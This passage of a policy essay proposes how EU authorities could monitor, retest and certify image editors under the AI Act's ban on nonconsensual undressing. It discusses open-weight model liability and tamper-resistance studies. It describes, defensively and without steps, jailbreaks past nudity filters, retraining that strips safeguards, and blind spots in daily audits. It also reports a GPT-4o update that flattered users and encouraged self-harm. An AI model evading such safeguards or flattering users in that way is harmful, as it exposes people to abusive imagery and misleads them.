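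Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked for firmer duties while the bill was still under negotiation. They wanted providers to review their security measures continuously, extend them where necessary, and let users report weaknesses. A channel for reporting weaknesses is a useful addition to a complaint form, since a researcher who finds a way past the filter may have no victim to name or picture to take down.

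Observing as little as possible would be a poor way for a company to take advantage of the word "observed", because reports count too. According to the European Commission, people and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, and there is a complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises. An authority could also treat a hosted service with no monitoring as inadequately protected from the start, since its provider could hardly show that the safeguards still work.

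Complaints can't replace monitoring because many victims never learn that a picture of them exists. A service with few complaints may be safe, or its users may be keeping the pictures private.

### What medical device makers do after a sale

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to actively collect information about a device once it is in use. They need a post-market surveillance plan that specifies how they will investigate complaints and which indicators and thresholds they will use to reassess the device's risks. For every class except the lowest, they must also write a periodic safety update report and update it at least once a year for class IIb and III devices and at least every two years for class IIa. The report includes sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device, which are needed to judge whether a given number of failures is high.

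Trend reporting covers problems that are individually minor or expected. The manufacturer must tell the authorities about a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity over its forecast, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk.

Manufacturers must report each serious incident individually, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer must investigate and, where necessary, take corrective action, such as modifying or recalling the device. It then sends users a field safety notice that explains the problem and what to do.

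Each of these duties has a workable equivalent for a hosted image editor. The deadlines in the right-hand column are suggestions.

| Medical device maker | Provider of an image editor |
|---|---|
| Surveillance plan with indicators and thresholds | Plan stating what the provider samples, how often, and how many failures set off an alarm |
| Periodic safety update report | Public report every six months with failure and false refusal rates, number of edits, complaints and repair times |
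| Trend report | Notice to the authority when failures rise significantly above the rate in the certification test |
| Serious incident report | Report of each new, repeatable way past the safeguards within 15 days, or two if its use is spreading |
| Corrective action and field safety notice | Repair, return to an earlier version or closure of the function, with a notice to companies whose apps use the model |

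Incidents are hard to separate from trends for images. Any prohibited image can do serious harm, but a service that just meets a 1% limit would still return 100 a day in the running example, and reporting each one separately would overwhelm the authority. Once a device manufacturer has found the cause of a series of similar incidents, it can agree with the authorities to send periodic summaries instead of individual reports. An image provider could likewise report the first case of a new method of misuse individually, then report only the number of later cases. It should report every confirmed failure involving child sexual abuse material, because the test for that material would permit none.

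A fix also needs checking, since Mindgard soon got past OpenAI's fix for nude deepfakes in ChatGPT. A provider should test a fix on fresh variants of the method as well as on the reported request. If 59 independent variants all fail to get past it, that supports the claim that at most 5% of such variants would succeed.

The AI Act requires post-market monitoring of this kind only for high-risk systems, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plans. Most image editors are not high-risk, but a certification scheme could still make monitoring a condition of keeping the certificate and suspend the certificate if the reports stop.

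### Changes that call for a new test

The provider of a hosted model may adjust its filters every week, so a full test after every change would be impractical. American medical device law offers a way to limit the work by letting the FDA, since 2022, approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then update its software without a new application if it follows the plan. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release.

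For an image editor, these changes should always lead to a full retest:

- The provider replaces the image model or retrains it.
- It adds a kind of input or output, such as video, voice or edits that combine several photographs.
- It opens a new route to the model, such as a public account or a connection for other companies' apps.
- It removes a filter or makes one more lenient.

Retraining belongs on the list even if the new data are harmless. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well open-weight language models resist tampering, cites several earlier findings that retraining for a benign purpose can weaken a model's safeguards. A provider that retrains its model to draw better hands could therefore unintentionally make it less safe.

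A shorter comparison is enough for smaller changes, such as new standing instructions or a version of the model that runs faster. The provider would send the same requests to the old and new versions and look at those they handle differently. Suppose that in 1,000 requests the new version fulfils 12 that the old one blocked, and blocks two that the old one fulfilled. If the two versions were equally safe, fewer than 1% of tests with 14 differences would produce a split at least this unfavourable to the new one, so the provider should hold the update back and test it fully.

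The provider should compare each update with the version that the laboratory certified. If it compared each update only with the previous week's version, twenty small changes could each pass and together double the failure rate. When an update makes a filter stricter, the provider should also run the comparison on lawful requests, since the filter may refuse more of them.

Some retests should follow events outside the company. If a new method of misuse becomes public, the provider should test against it within days, even if no one has reported a case on its own service. Changes to prices or button colours need no test.

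### A daily audit and its blind spot

Suppose the provider in the running example randomly samples 500 requests a day that its filters, moderators or users have flagged as prohibited, and people check how many succeeded. At the certified rate of 1%, they should find about five that did. The count will vary by chance, so the provider needs an alarm level that the count will rarely reach unless something has changed.

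An alarm at 12 successes would sound falsely on about 0.5% of days, or roughly twice a year. If the true rate rose to 3%, the alarm would sound on about 82% of days, so the provider would probably learn of the problem on the first day and almost certainly by the second. The same alarm is much less sensitive to smaller increases:

| True success rate | Expected successes in 500 requests | Chance of 12 or more |
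|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1.5% | 7.5 | 8% |
| 2% | 10 | 30% |
| 3% | 15 | 82% |

The alarm would take almost two weeks on average to detect a rise to 1.5%, and the service would return 50 extra prohibited pictures on each of those days. Adding up each week's results helps. An alarm set at 49 successes in 3,500 requests would catch a rise to 1.5% in about 70% of weeks and give a false alarm about once every 16 months.

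The alarm level should depend on the product's own test result. If a service achieved 0.2% in its certification test, its daily audit should find about one success. If the rate rose fivefold to 1%, an alarm at 12 would almost never sound, while an alarm at five would sound on 56% of days. The alarm at five would sound on only about 0.4% of days if the rate stayed at 0.2%. Trend reporting requires the same approach of device makers. Setting the alarm this way also makes it harder for a provider to let a good safeguard decline to the legal limit unnoticed.

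These figures assume that requests are independent, but in the Delft data on Grok, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. One such user could set off the alarm alone on a busy day. The provider should therefore sample at most one request per account per day and examine the heaviest users separately.

The larger weakness is that the audit covers only requests that a person or program has recognised as prohibited. Suppose 9,000 of the day's 10,000 prohibited requests are of familiar kinds and 1% of them succeed, producing 90 prohibited pictures. The other 1,000 use a new wording that the filters misclassify as an ordinary edit, and half of them succeed. The service returns 590 prohibited pictures, a true rate of 5.9%, but the audit still finds about five successes in 500, so the safeguard appears to be working.

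Sampling from all edits would hardly help. Even on that bad day, only 59 edits in a million would be prohibited, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than one on average. It would be more efficient to run a slower, more sensitive program over the finished pictures and select those that show more bare skin than the original. If the program selected 1% of edits and caught nearly all the prohibited ones, people checking 2,000 of the selected pictures would find about 12 prohibited ones on the bad day, compared with two on a normal day. The program should come from a different supplier than the live filter, or it may miss the same pictures the filter does.

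This intrudes on customers' privacy, since most of the 2,000 pictures would be lawful and their owners would probably not expect a stranger to look at them. The provider could blur faces, delete the pictures after grading and keep only the counts. It could also learn about new wordings without looking at any customer's pictures, by following public forums and paying researchers who report weaknesses.

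### Models that nobody can recall

Corrective action works only if the provider still controls the product. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

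Most of the measures in the table for hosted editors therefore fail for an open-weight model. The developer can't see requests, audit results or suspend accounts. It can supply a filter with the model, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch the filter off. Identifying the certified model is easier, however, because a downloaded file does not change by itself. A certificate can identify the exact file by its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

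Recital 12 allows for this: corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, with open-source release given as an example. For an open-weight developer, reasonable measures might include removing the faulty version from its official download page, publishing a repaired one, warning companies known to use the model, and asking hosting platforms to take down copies altered for abuse. Old copies would remain in circulation, but many lawful users would switch to the repaired version.

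A developer could argue that it chose an irreversible release and so can correct little afterward. If authorities accepted this without asking for anything in return, they would reward companies for giving up control. The recital softens the duty to correct because of the release strategy, but it still requires preventive measures adequate for the system. A developer that knows it can't repair its model later should have to provide stronger evidence before release, for instance that the model passes the test with the supplied filter switched off.

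Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer first offers partial access and watches for unexpected uses. An image company could run a new model on its own servers for six months, auditing it daily and correcting the problems it finds, and publish the parameters only if the results are good. The delay would annoy researchers, but it would let the developer find many weaknesses while it could still repair them.

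It is also unclear whether Article 5 covers a bare file of parameters. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to practices that Article 5 prohibits. But the ban applies to AI systems, and under the Act's recitals a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes a model with a ready-made program for generating pictures has probably released a system, but one that publishes only the parameters might not have. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, which suggests that the legislators did not want open developers to escape the ban altogether, and the Commission's guidelines should settle the question.

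### Who answers for an altered copy

Köver reports that under the new rules, anyone who deliberately alters an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as an independent new system. This is not explicit in Article 5 or recital 12. Under Article 25, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original company is no longer the provider of that specific system. The Act's general definition of a provider has much the same effect for an image generator, since it covers anyone who develops a system and offers it under their own name, even free of charge.

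The original developer remains responsible for the model it released. If that model produces prohibited pictures without significant technical modification, a later company's changes do not excuse the developer. Both companies could then be in breach of the ban, the developer for the original model and the later company for its altered copy.

Article 25 also requires the original provider of a high-risk system to help the new provider by sharing documentation and known failure modes and giving access for testing, unless the original provider has ruled out high-risk use. A similar duty would be useful for image models. For example, a small company that adapts an open model for medical illustration needs to know which safeguards its retraining is likely to damage.

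The AI Act is harder to apply to someone who strips the safeguards from a model at home and shares nothing. That person offers no system to others, and the Act's duties for deployers do not cover purely personal, non-professional use. The Act therefore probably offers no remedy, though the police may still have a case under national criminal law.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argue against making the original developer liable for every misuse, because even a careful developer can't rule out circumvention. They fear that unlimited liability would endanger open-source development, and want legislators to consider extra protection for open developers who take reasonable precautions. Köver also worries that overregulation would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. This concern has some merit, because a company with its own servers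 can monitor users and repair mistakes, so a rule requiring perfect control would favour hosted services.

There is also a case for holding the original developer responsible. At least two of the undressing sites that Mantzarlis and Shultz tested named the open-weight model Qwen as the one they use. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also note that open models often pass through several developers in different countries, which makes it hard to say who is accountable. If the person who removed the safeguards is anonymous, making that person liable may protect nobody, and the original developer may be the only company an authority can find.

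The finding about Qwen is suggestive but can't settle the dispute, because the label may be wrong and the sites may have altered the model. The developer's own safeguards are at fault only if the model would undress people as released. An authority can check this by downloading the same version and running the test with donated photographs on its own computers. If the unaltered model passes, the authority should pursue the site. It could also press the companies that keep such sites running, since Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the sites still relied on mainstream services such as Cloudflare and Google.

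Limiting liability in this way seems right, as long as authorities run the test. Without the test, a developer could blame unknown modifiers for pictures its own model produces.

### How long built-in safeguards survive retraining

Users can remove a separate filter, so researchers have tried to build safeguards into the model itself that retraining does not easily undo. They usually measure this tamper resistance in training steps, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters. Almost all of this research concerns text models, so it is only a rough guide for regulators of image models.

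In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed dangerous material from the training data before training the model. They reasoned that a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, which a little retraining can recover, while a model that never learned it must be taught from the beginning. They reported that models trained on data filtered to remove information about biological threats withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on that subject, far more than with earlier methods.

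More recent work is less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight language models, five of them with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. This limit matters because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but give useless answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a specific and convincing answer to a harmful request, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

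According to the same study, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other teams test those defences, the best hold for only several hundred. This is probably partly because developers try fewer settings when testing their own work.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection to *Deep Ignorance*. It argues that the absence of dangerous information in a model puts no limit on how quickly the model can learn it. Related knowledge may transfer, and the speed of learning also depends on how the model's parameters are arranged. Two models can therefore give identical answers to every question and still respond differently to retraining. With little effort, the researchers gave an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance as a filtered one just by changing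 this arrangement. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own.

Filtering may still make the released model safer when used unmodified, which is Article 5's main concern. But filtering out nudity seems less likely to give lasting protection than filtering out biology. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering can give lasting protection when it removes an entire scientific field, but not when it targets simpler tendencies, such as toxicity. Drawing a naked body is probably more like a simple tendency, since a model that already draws people well has little left to learn. Nobody has yet measured this for image generators as thoroughly as Hossain and colleagues did for text.

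### Whether a laboratory could certify tamper resistance

A laboratory could run such a test quite easily, because it can download the model and needs no cooperation from the developer. It would give engineers a fixed amount of computing time and a fixed number of pictures, let them try a published set of retraining methods with many settings, and record the attempt that used the fewest resources to raise the failure rate above, say, 10% without making the model's ordinary pictures worse. The protocol in *TamperBench* is a good template, though only authorised bodies could apply it to child sexual abuse material.

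The result would be hard to turn into a pass mark. If engineers remove the safeguard for €200, the laboratory knows that removing it costs no more than that. Someone with a better method may succeed soon afterwards even if the engineers fail. A developer could also raise its score without making its model any safer, as the experiment with rearranged parameters shows.

Even an honest score would have limited meaning, because a person who retrains an image model can upload the altered copy for everyone else to use. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work burdensome. That might deter casual misusers in the first weeks after release, but it would do little once an altered copy was circulating.

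For now, a certificate for an open-weight model should cover only the unaltered file and give the model's failure rates with and without the supplied filter. The laboratory can add what its engineers spent on retraining the model and whether they succeeded, as information for buyers and authorities. A website that builds its service on the model would need its own test.
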